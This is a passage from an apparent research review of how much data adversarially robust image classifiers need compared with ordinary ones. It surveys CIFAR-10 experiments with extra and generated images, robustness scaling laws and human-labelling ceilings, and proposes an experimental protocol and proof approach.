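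Uesato and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong labels by training the label-guessing network on between 500 and 20,000 images, which gave it error rates from 48% down to 7%. Robust accuracy hardly changed while the error stayed below about 23%, and the unlabelled images still helped even at 48%. Standard accuracy was much more sensitive, falling by about 0.8 points for each extra point of label error. They argue that robust accuracy is less sensitive because a robust network uses the extra images mainly to learn where its predictions should stay constant, and a wrongly labelled image still helps with that.

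These figures also allow a rough estimate of the sample complexity ratio, which Uesato and colleagues do not give. An ordinary network reached 52% standard accuracy from 500 images. Robust accuracy rose from 32.5% at 4,000 labelled images to 55.5% at 36,000, or about 7 points per doubling, so it would have reached 52% at about 26,000 images. At 48% error, the ratio is therefore about 50. A stronger attack lowered the robust accuracy of comparable networks by about five points, which would raise the ratio to about 80.

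Both values, like the crude estimate from the 2018 network, are of the same order as √d, which is 55 for CIFAR-10. This agreement is only weak evidence for the Gaussian law, because all three estimates depend on how well adversarial training uses its images.

### Relevance of the extra pictures

Extra images help less when they are less similar to the test images. Uesato and colleagues reached 54.1% robust accuracy with 32,000 unlabelled images from CIFAR-10, but 48.6% with the same number from the web collection. At 7 points per doubling, the web images helped only about as much as half that number of CIFAR-10 images would.

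Adding more web pictures can reduce robustness. Uesato and colleagues trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set plus 200,000 web pictures and reached 53.4% accuracy against their strongest attack. With 500,000 web pictures, accuracy fell to 49.0%, which they attribute to a larger share of pictures outside the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues selected their 500,000 pictures differently, and those pictures improved robustness. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) also reports a gain of 1.83 points from increasing the number of extra pictures from 200,000 to 500,000. The drop that Uesato and colleagues saw was therefore probably due to the choice of pictures, not to a limit on how much extra data is useful.

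The benefit of extra data also depends on network size. Uesato and colleagues found that robust accuracy was low even on the images in their enlarged training sets, a sign that the network was too small. Increasing its depth from 34 layers to 106 raised robust accuracy from 53.4% to 56.3% with the same 200,000 extra images. Experiments that add data without enlarging the network can therefore understate how much the data help.

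### Generated pictures

Relevant web photographs are limited, but an image generator can produce as many pictures as a researcher can train on. Researchers including Gowal and colleagues in 2021 and Wang and colleagues in 2023 improved robustness on CIFAR-10 by training on generated pictures. Work from this period used up to 50 million of them. Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack.

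Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this approach could go. They trained eight networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures, and showed each picture to a network only once. The pictures came from three kinds of generator at seven levels of quality, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated and real pictures after a standard network has processed them. It is zero when the statistics match, and it ranged from 1.65 to 35.54 in this study.

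They then fitted a formula for the test loss L, which combines performance on attacked and unaltered images. With N parameters and D training pictures, it is

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. The third, E′, remains however large both become. Picture quality enters through the last two constants:

B′ = B·(1 + FID)^(−0.28) and E′ = E·(1 + FID)^0.16

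The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. Bartoldson and colleagues convert the loss L to robust accuracy with the linear formula accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496·L. This is accuracy under an attack with 40 gradient steps, which is typically about one percentage point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack.

The table shows what the formula implies for the best generator with the largest network in the fit, and for perfect images with a network of unlimited size.

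| Training pictures | FID 1.65, 316 million parameters | FID 0, unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 63% | 68% |
| 100 million | 71% | 79% |
| 1 billion | 74% | 83% |
| 10 billion | 76% | 86% |
| Unlimited | 79% | 90% |

With β at 0.23, halving the part of the loss that depends on data takes about 20 times as many images. Bartoldson and colleagues measured a robust learning curve over a far wider range than any before it. They fitted no matching formula to ordinary training, however, so there is no standard exponent to compare with this one, and their result doesn't give a sample complexity ratio.

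The formula did help in training better networks. It showed that the previous record network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with less than a third of the parameters, trained on more pictures with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59% under AutoAttack. The best network had 366 million parameters and reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% standard accuracy. It was trained on 500 million generated pictures, of which 300 million were distinct, mixed with one CIFAR-10 photograph for every seven generated pictures.

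Going much further this way would take an impractical amount of computation. Each step of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, because the program must first search for an attack on every picture. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with perfect pictures. That would occupy 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024 for about 3,000 years, and is about 700 million times the computation used for their best network. By their formula, the most efficient way to use 10³⁰ operations is to train a network of about 3 trillion parameters on 45 trillion pictures.

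### Whether 90% is a real ceiling

A ceiling near 90% would make the sample complexity ratio infinite for any robust error below 10%.

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for the cause in the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that fooled their best network after AutoAttack altered them. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, labelled the altered versions. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original object. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong label, for example when the attack had made a horse look like a dog.

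Assuming people would correctly label the other 7,371 attacked images, their average accuracy on all 10,000 is 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%. Most of the network's errors are therefore still errors by human standards.

Both 90% figures are uncertain, which makes their agreement less impressive. The ceiling is extrapolated far beyond the data, and a second formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted has a remaining loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would put the ceiling at 87%. The human figure comes from three members of the team that ran the study, who had no special training. The reported drop in accuracy implies that they also mislabelled at least a tenth of the 2,629 images in their unaltered form, so some of the images were hard even before they were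 altered.

Human errors also can't establish what a classifier could achieve. Yang and colleagues found no CIFAR-10 image close enough to one of another class for an attacker to make the two identical, so a classifier might recover the original label from traces that people don't notice. People's ability to recognise attacked photographs is still a reason to believe that good robust classifiers exist, but the study of human errors weakens this argument, because people seem to fail on about 7% of CIFAR-10 images when the attacker targets a robust network at 8/255.

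### Whether the original photographs were enough

Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a network on 300 million generated images and no original photographs. It reached 93.27% standard accuracy and 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, one point higher than the 70.69% Wang and colleagues reached with a mix of generated images and real photographs.

A generator's output depends only on its design, its training images and random numbers. If the generators had learned only from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, everything specific that the network learned about the ten classes would have come from those images. Training the generators, producing the pictures and training the network would then form a single learning procedure that turns 50,000 examples into a classifier with a robust error of 28.3%, so reaching that error would require at most 50,000 examples.

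Bartoldson and colleagues do not state which images their three kinds of generator were trained on, so the conclusion depends on the generators having seen only CIFAR-10. A generator trained on other photographs could pass on information that CIFAR-10 lacks. They also chose learning rates and batch sizes by accuracy on the test images, although a few such choices can convey very little information about those images.

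In the Gaussian model, training on a generator's output would not help. A generator fitted to n examples would centre its two classes on the average of those examples, and a learner trained on unlimited samples from it would recover the same average. On CIFAR-10, however, generated data seems to help a great deal. Direct adversarial training on the 50,000 photographs gave Rice and colleagues at most 56.8% robust accuracy, though with a smaller network and a weaker attack. If the condition holds, the same photographs can support about 15 points more robust accuracy than direct training achieved.

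The estimated ratio then depends on whether one counts the generated images or the original ones. A straight line on a logarithmic scale between two results from Uesato and colleagues, 52% from 500 images and 93% from 20,000, puts 71.7% standard accuracy at about 3,000 images. Dividing the 300 million generated images by 3,000 gives a ratio of 100,000, while dividing the 50,000 original images by 3,000 gives about 17. Only the second ratio compares amounts of real data, and it is well below both √d and the earlier estimates of 50 to 80. The true ratio could be lower, because fewer than 50,000 real images might be enough for the robust task, or higher, because a generator might also reduce the number needed for the standard task.

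This argument covers robust accuracies only up to about 72%, so it doesn't establish whether 50,000 photographs contain enough information to reach 85%. The fitted formula gives a ceiling of about 84% for pictures from the best generator and 90% for perfect pictures. The gap might exist because the original photographs lack some information, or because the generator fails to capture everything in them.

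### Changing the learner instead of the data

If adversarial training uses its images inefficiently, a better method should raise robust accuracy without new data. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) tested a simple change of this kind in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*. Before passing an image to the network, they add random noise to every pixel and then repeatedly apply a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations but keeps sharp edges.

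The noise makes the classifier random, so the table includes a version of AutoAttack that averages over many random draws. This version is the fairer test for networks with the filter.

| Network | Generated pictures | Noise and filter | AutoAttack | Averaging version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | No | 61.60% | – |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | Yes | 69.60% | 67.2% |
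| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | No | 64.40% | – |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | Yes | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WideResNet-82-12 | 150 million | No | 71.41% | – |
| WideResNet-82-12 | 50 million | Yes | 74.32% | 73.00% |

Adding the filter helped the smaller network more than using 20 times as many generated images and six times as many training passes. Like the thresholding layer of Schmidt and colleagues, the filter builds some knowledge about images into the network, but it also works on CIFAR-10.

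Defences that alter the input have a poor record, because they often hide the gradients that attackers follow without making the network more robust. Stalder and colleagues suspect that hidden gradients explain some of their gain at large perturbations. Under an attack they wrote to avoid this problem, the filter still improved accuracy at the usual perturbation budget. Someone may find a stronger attack, so the 73% is less certain than the same figure would be for a network without random noise.

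*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the RobustBench record for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 75.28% robust accuracy in July 2026, with 93.6% standard accuracy. The record network combines the architecture of Bartoldson and colleagues' best network with MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after training. Its robust accuracy is only 1.6 points above their 2024 result, and MeanSparse does not rely on extra images.

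### Larger photographs

Almost all of this evidence comes from 32-by-32-pixel images. ImageNet has 49 times as many input coordinates, so experiments on it could in principle show whether the data requirement grows with the pixel dimension. Bunzel averaged the accuracies of all the robust networks on RobustBench, and the table adds the difference between the two averages.

| Image set | d | Budget | Networks | Mean standard accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Difference |
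|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 34 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 34 points |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 26 points |

Robust networks lose no more accuracy under attack on ImageNet than on the small images. This gives no sign that the data requirement grows quickly with the dimension d, but the comparison is loose. The attack budget on ImageNet is half as large, the training set has about 26 times as many images, and the networks differ in size, training method and use of extra data. A difference in accuracy is also a poor guide to the ratio, as the made-up tasks at the start showed. Isolating the effect of dimension would require training on the same photographs at several resolutions.

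### Web-scale collections

Most networks trained on the largest datasets, which contain billions of images, were not adversarially trained. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues compared 36 existing networks whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a network gets wrong after the attack, fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data.

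Most of that trend may be due to network size. Larger networks usually have larger training sets (the correlation in this sample is 0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both at once, a tenfold increase in data lowered the attack success rate by only 0.46 points, while a tenfold increase in parameters lowered it by 12.5. Between the smallest training set, with 1.2 million images, and the largest, with 22 billion, the estimated drop due to data is about 2 points when the fit includes network size and 13 when it does not.

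The small remaining effect doesn't show that data are unimportant, because the networks also differ in architecture, training objective and how carefully their images were selected. DINOv2, trained on 142 million curated images, did slightly better than networks trained on about 155 times as many. Among CLIP-family networks with the same architecture, those trained on more data were almost always more robust.

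A more basic limitation is the choice of attacks, which include geometric masks and image corruptions. None caps the change to each pixel at a value such as 8/255, and none uses the network's gradients to search for the worst possible change. A network can withstand all of these attacks and still fail completely under AutoAttack. Zimmerli and colleagues recommend testing whether the trends hold for gradient-based attacks.

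A study of ordinarily trained networks cannot reveal how much data the best robust learner needs. When Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 images to CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained network still had no robust accuracy, while adversarial training on the same images gained seven points of robust accuracy. CLIP is a similar case on a far larger scale. Salvatore and colleagues found that the inputs it accepts fill nearly all of image space, but its training never penalised it for changing its answer under a small perturbation.

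## What a decisive test would need

All estimates of the ratio so far come from photographs whose lowest possible robust error is unknown, and almost all of those photographs are 32 pixels wide. A better test would use artificial images from a known distribution. The experimenter could then calculate the lowest possible robust error and change one property of the images at a time. Most of the parts for this test already exist, though researchers usually built them for other purposes.

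### What each claim predicts

An experimenter would fix the attack budget and measure the sample complexity ratio at several image sizes. Doubling an image's width and height multiplies d by four and √d by two. The experimenter would then vary the intrinsic dimension while keeping the image size fixed.

| Hypothesis about the ratio | Width and height doubled | Intrinsic dimension doubled |
|---|---|---|
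| Constant | No change | No change |
| Grows as √d | Doubles | No change |
| Depends on intrinsic dimension | No change | Rises |
| Grows faster than in the Gaussian model | More than doubles | No prediction |

The experimenter has to vary resolution and intrinsic dimension separately, because a sharper photograph may also vary in more independent directions. Raising the intrinsic dimension makes ordinary learning harder too. Pope and colleagues cite earlier theory in which the number of examples needed to learn a smooth boundary grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension and does not depend on the number of pixels. The ratio of examples needed for robust learning to those needed for ordinary learning rises only if the robust number grows even faster, so the experimenter has to measure both.

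The weakest claim is that robustness on images requires some extra data. It predicts only that the ratio stays clearly above one, no matter how good the robust learner becomes.

### Image sets with a known distribution

Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, built 15 sets of artificial images, 12 of faces and 3 of handwritten digits. Each has two classes, such as smiling and not smiling. They model a class as a collection of flat sheets in the space of pixel values, and a random image is

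x = μ + Az + η

Here μ is the centre of a randomly chosen sheet, the columns of A are the directions in which it extends (10 for faces, 6 for digits), z is a list of standard normal numbers, and η is slight independent noise in each pixel, which gives the sheet its thickness. The model is fitted to real pictures and then used to generate new images. It gives the probability of any image under each class, so the best standard classifier picks the class that makes the image more probable. That classifier's accuracy was close to 100% on every dataset.

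They also prove that if all the sheets are equally thin and well separated, then for almost every image this classifier resists any change shorter than half the smallest distance between sheets of opposite classes. The lowest robust error is then close to zero, whatever the number of pixels. But if one class has a thin sheet and the other has a thick cloud around it, a tiny step off the sheet makes the other class more probable, so even the best standard classifier is fragile.

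On the equally thin version of the smiling faces, an attacker needed an average Euclidean change of 3.14 to fool the best classifier and 0.86 to fool an ordinarily trained convolutional network. Training on more fresh images, up to a million, brought no significant improvement across the five face tasks tested. Fooling a support vector machine with a radial kernel, an older method that compares a new image with selected training images, took a change of 2.23 after it was trained on the same data as the network. Adversarial training made the networks robust at only one of the settings tried, and their standard accuracy then fell well below the support vector machine's.

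These images are somewhat blurry and fall into only two classes. Richardson and Weiss report the average size of a successful attack, not the share of images that an attacker can break within a fixed budget. Their guarantee is also for Euclidean length. In a 64 by 64 colour image, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes of Euclidean length up to 3.5, so a guarantee of about 3 would not cover all of them.

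*Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (Theisen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns Gaussian noise into images. Each class starts as one Gaussian cloud. Because an invertible transformation loses no information, the lowest possible standard error is the same for the images as for the clouds, where it can be calculated. Multiplying the variance of every cloud by τ² raises this error as τ grows, so experimenters can use τ to control how much the classes overlap.

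The same method fails for robust error because the transformation stretches some distances and shrinks others, which changes what an attacker can reach. The flow also has as many noise inputs as pixels, so the experimenter cannot give its images a low intrinsic dimension. The error calculation needs so much memory at 64 by 64 pixels that Theisen and colleagues stopped at 32 by 32.

The letters generated by Stutz and colleagues offer a different advantage, because a program that randomly shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter could draw it at any resolution, not only the original 28 by 28 pixels. On these letters, adversarial training needed 1.5 to 2 times as many images as ordinary training to reach the same standard accuracy. The sample complexity ratio would instead compare the number of images needed for robust accuracy with the number needed for standard accuracy. Stutz and colleagues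 also did not calculate the lowest robust error, and letters are nearly black and white, so thresholding might remove a gap that photographs have.

The dog pictures generated by Pope and colleagues are more realistic, and an experimenter can adjust their intrinsic dimension. But the generator, a version of BigGAN, produces images only at 128 by 128 pixels, so it cannot supply the same pictures at higher resolution. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) points out that calculating the probability of an image under such generators is too complex, so the best possible classifier is also unknown.

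Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, get around this with a bound. Suppose a generator moves its picture by a Euclidean distance of at most L for each unit of change in its Gaussian inputs. Then a classifier with standard error α in every class has a robust error of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With α = 5% and ε equal to L, this is about 26%. The bound falls to zero as α does, so it sets no floor for a classifier that makes no standard errors. On pictures modelled on MNIST and ImageNet, the robust networks of the time were far below the accuracy that the bound allows.

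The sheets of Richardson and Weiss are the best starting point because an experimenter can choose the number of directions in each sheet, the distance between sheets and the noise in each pixel, and can calculate the probability of any image. Repeating the test on the letters and the BigGAN pictures could then show whether the results hold for less artificial images.

### A protocol

1. **Draw fresh images from a family of distributions.** A learner built for one fixed distribution needs no examples, so the experimenter should generate many tasks, with different sheets in each, and average over them. The learner may know how the family works but not which member it faces. Training, tuning and test images should all be new.

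2. **Bound the lowest robust error from both sides.** The optimal standard classifier is not enough, since it can be fragile when a better robust classifier exists. A classifier built with full knowledge of the sheets gives an upper bound. Optimal transport gives a lower bound, which Bhagoji and colleagues can calculate exactly for two Gaussian classes. The test should start with two classes, because Dai and colleagues found the full calculation for many classes prohibitively expensive.

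3. **Set each target a fixed distance above its own optimum.** The experimenter should repeat the comparison at several distances and also report equal total errors, because the two kinds of target can give very different ratios. The standard and robust targets also need separate classifiers. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives examples in which several classifiers share the lowest robust error but differ in standard error.

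4. **Change resolution, intrinsic dimension and class overlap one at a time.** Two controls would check the method. Copying every pixel into a block of four must leave the ratio unchanged. Pure Gaussian data must reproduce the ratio that theory predicts.

5. **Tune the standard and robust learners equally.** Both should get the same number of trials, the same choice of network sizes and the same freedom to stop early. The candidates should include kernel methods and votes among several networks, since Montasser and others have proved that a vote can succeed where every single classifier from the class fails.

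6. **Count each kind of data separately.** Labelled images, unlabelled images and images used for pretraining should have separate totals. If a learner trains on generated pictures, the images that trained its generator count too.

7. **Measure robust error from both sides.** A strong attack gives only a lower bound on the error. A certificate, which is a proof that no allowed change alters the classifier's answer for a given image, gives an upper bound. The learner has reached its target for certain only when the upper bound is below it.

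A small error in the estimated minimum loss can change the measured data requirement threefold. In the formula fitted by Bartoldson and colleagues, with perfect images and an unlimited network, 100 million images bring the test loss to 0.14 above the minimum of 0.48. Someone who used their other estimate of the minimum, 0.52, would set the target 0.04 too high, and the same curve reaches that target with only 34 million images.

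### How wide the range has to be

Suppose ordinary learning needs 1,000 images at every image size, and robust learning needs 20,000 at 32 by 32 pixels. These numbers are invented, but a ratio of 20 is close to the lowest estimate for CIFAR-10. The table gives the number of images robust learning would need at other sizes under three hypotheses.

| Picture size, in colour | d | Constant ratio | Ratio grows as √d | Ratio grows as in the worked Gaussian example |
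|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 | 768 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 16,000 |
| 32 by 32 | 3,072 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 64 by 64 | 12,288 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 28,000 |
| 128 by 128 | 49,152 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| 256 by 256 | 196,608 | 20,000 | 160,000 | 64,000 |

The last column follows the averaging learner in the worked example, which needs 4, 5, 7, 10 and 16 Gaussian examples at these five dimensions. This number rises fourfold while √d rises sixteenfold. An experimenter who found a fourfold rise in the ratio for images and compared it with √d might conclude that images do not behave like Gaussian data, even though the ratio had grown exactly as it does in the Gaussian model. The right comparison is therefore with a calculated Gaussian curve.

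Suppose each measured ratio has a standard error of a factor of two. With only the 32-pixel and 64-pixel images, a constant ratio and √d growth differ by 0.7 standard errors, too little to favor either. With all five sizes, the slope of a fitted line separates them by about 3.2 standard errors. The Gaussian curve lies halfway between, 1.6 standard errors from each. To separate it from both by 3.2 standard errors, the experimenter would have to reduce the standard error of each ratio to a factor of 1.4.

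A factor of 1.4 in data is hard to detect where the learning curve is flat. If robust accuracy rises by only half a point with each doubling of the data, a factor of 1.4 changes it by a quarter of a point. Pope and colleagues used 1,700 test images, which gives a sampling error of about 1.2 points when accuracy is near 50%. Reducing that error to a quarter of a point takes 40,000 test images, which a generator can easily supply. The target error rates should still be set where the curve is steep.

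The training sets also have to extend beyond the predicted sizes, or some curves will never cross their targets. With a factor of four added in each direction, the robust sets run from 2,500 to 640,000 images and the standard ones from 250 to 4,000. Doubling the size at each step gives nine robust sets and five standard ones. Training on each set at five image resolutions, with five repeats, takes 350 runs before any tuning. Bartoldson and colleagues made 238 runs, all on 32 by 32 images, so the test would take a lot of compute but be feasible.

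### Why a gap also needs a proof

Even a perfect version of this experiment would give only upper bounds on sample complexity. If some learner reached the robust target with 20,000 images at every resolution, the ratio could never exceed 20,000, so it could not keep growing as √d. If the measured requirement rose with resolution, the result would be less informative, because the cause could be the data or the learners.

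Richardson and Weiss's experiments on face images show how easily the second case could mislead. Someone who tested only convolutional networks with ordinary training would have seen no gain in robustness up to a million images, and might have concluded that the task needs far more data. But the support vector machine showed that the data were sufficient for a much more robust classifier.

Establishing a gap would require a proof that no learner can do better on a particular family of image-like distributions. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* rules out a gap between the two worst cases over all distributions, so the proof can't be that general.

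Schmidt and colleagues' argument for Gaussian data suggests how such a proof could work. One member of the family is drawn at random, as the mean vector was in the Gaussian case, and several members are still plausible after n examples. Averaging the positive class over these members, weighted by their plausibility, gives a distribution P₊, and averaging the negative class the same way gives P₋. The best learner's expected robust error is exactly the lowest robust error any classifier could achieve on P₊ and P₋, averaged over training sets. This holds for any family because robust error is an average over examples. The proof then has to show that, when n is small, an attacker can make a substantial share of P₊ coincide with P₋.

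For that to happen, a good robust classifier has to exist for each member of the family, since otherwise the gap is trivial. The learner should also be given what we know about photographs, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the picture. A proof about a learner without this knowledge would apply to a harder problem than training image networks.

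The most contestable assumption is that the learner has more unknowns to estimate as the number of pixels grows. The data needed for robustness would grow with resolution only if a sharper picture added details whose relation to the class is uncertain, and if the learner could learn that relation only slowly from examples. The Gaussian model meets both conditions, because every coordinate has its own unknown mean and the noise rises with d. If the unknown part of an image family were only 20 numbers at any resolution, there would be no obvious source for a √d law. Someone who wanted to apply the proof to photographs would have to show that their fine details are more like the Gaussian coordinates than like the 20-number family.

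Proving that robust learning needs more data also requires both a lower bound on the examples needed for robust learning and an upper bound on the examples needed for ordinary learning. Standard upper bounds can be too loose to show the gap. Schmidt and colleagues point out that in the Gaussian model, the usual margin-based bounds suggest that even ordinary learning needs a number of examples that grows with the dimension d, although one example is enough.

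The bounds also need explicit constants, because a bound with an unknown constant might rule out nothing for images of realistic size. Dan and colleagues set a useful standard for Gaussian data by pairing their lower bound with an efficient method that nearly matches it. For image-like data, a family of thin sheets with unknown positions might be simple enough for a similar proof and realistic enough to train networks on. The proof would give a lower bound on the number of images needed, and the trained networks would give an upper bound.
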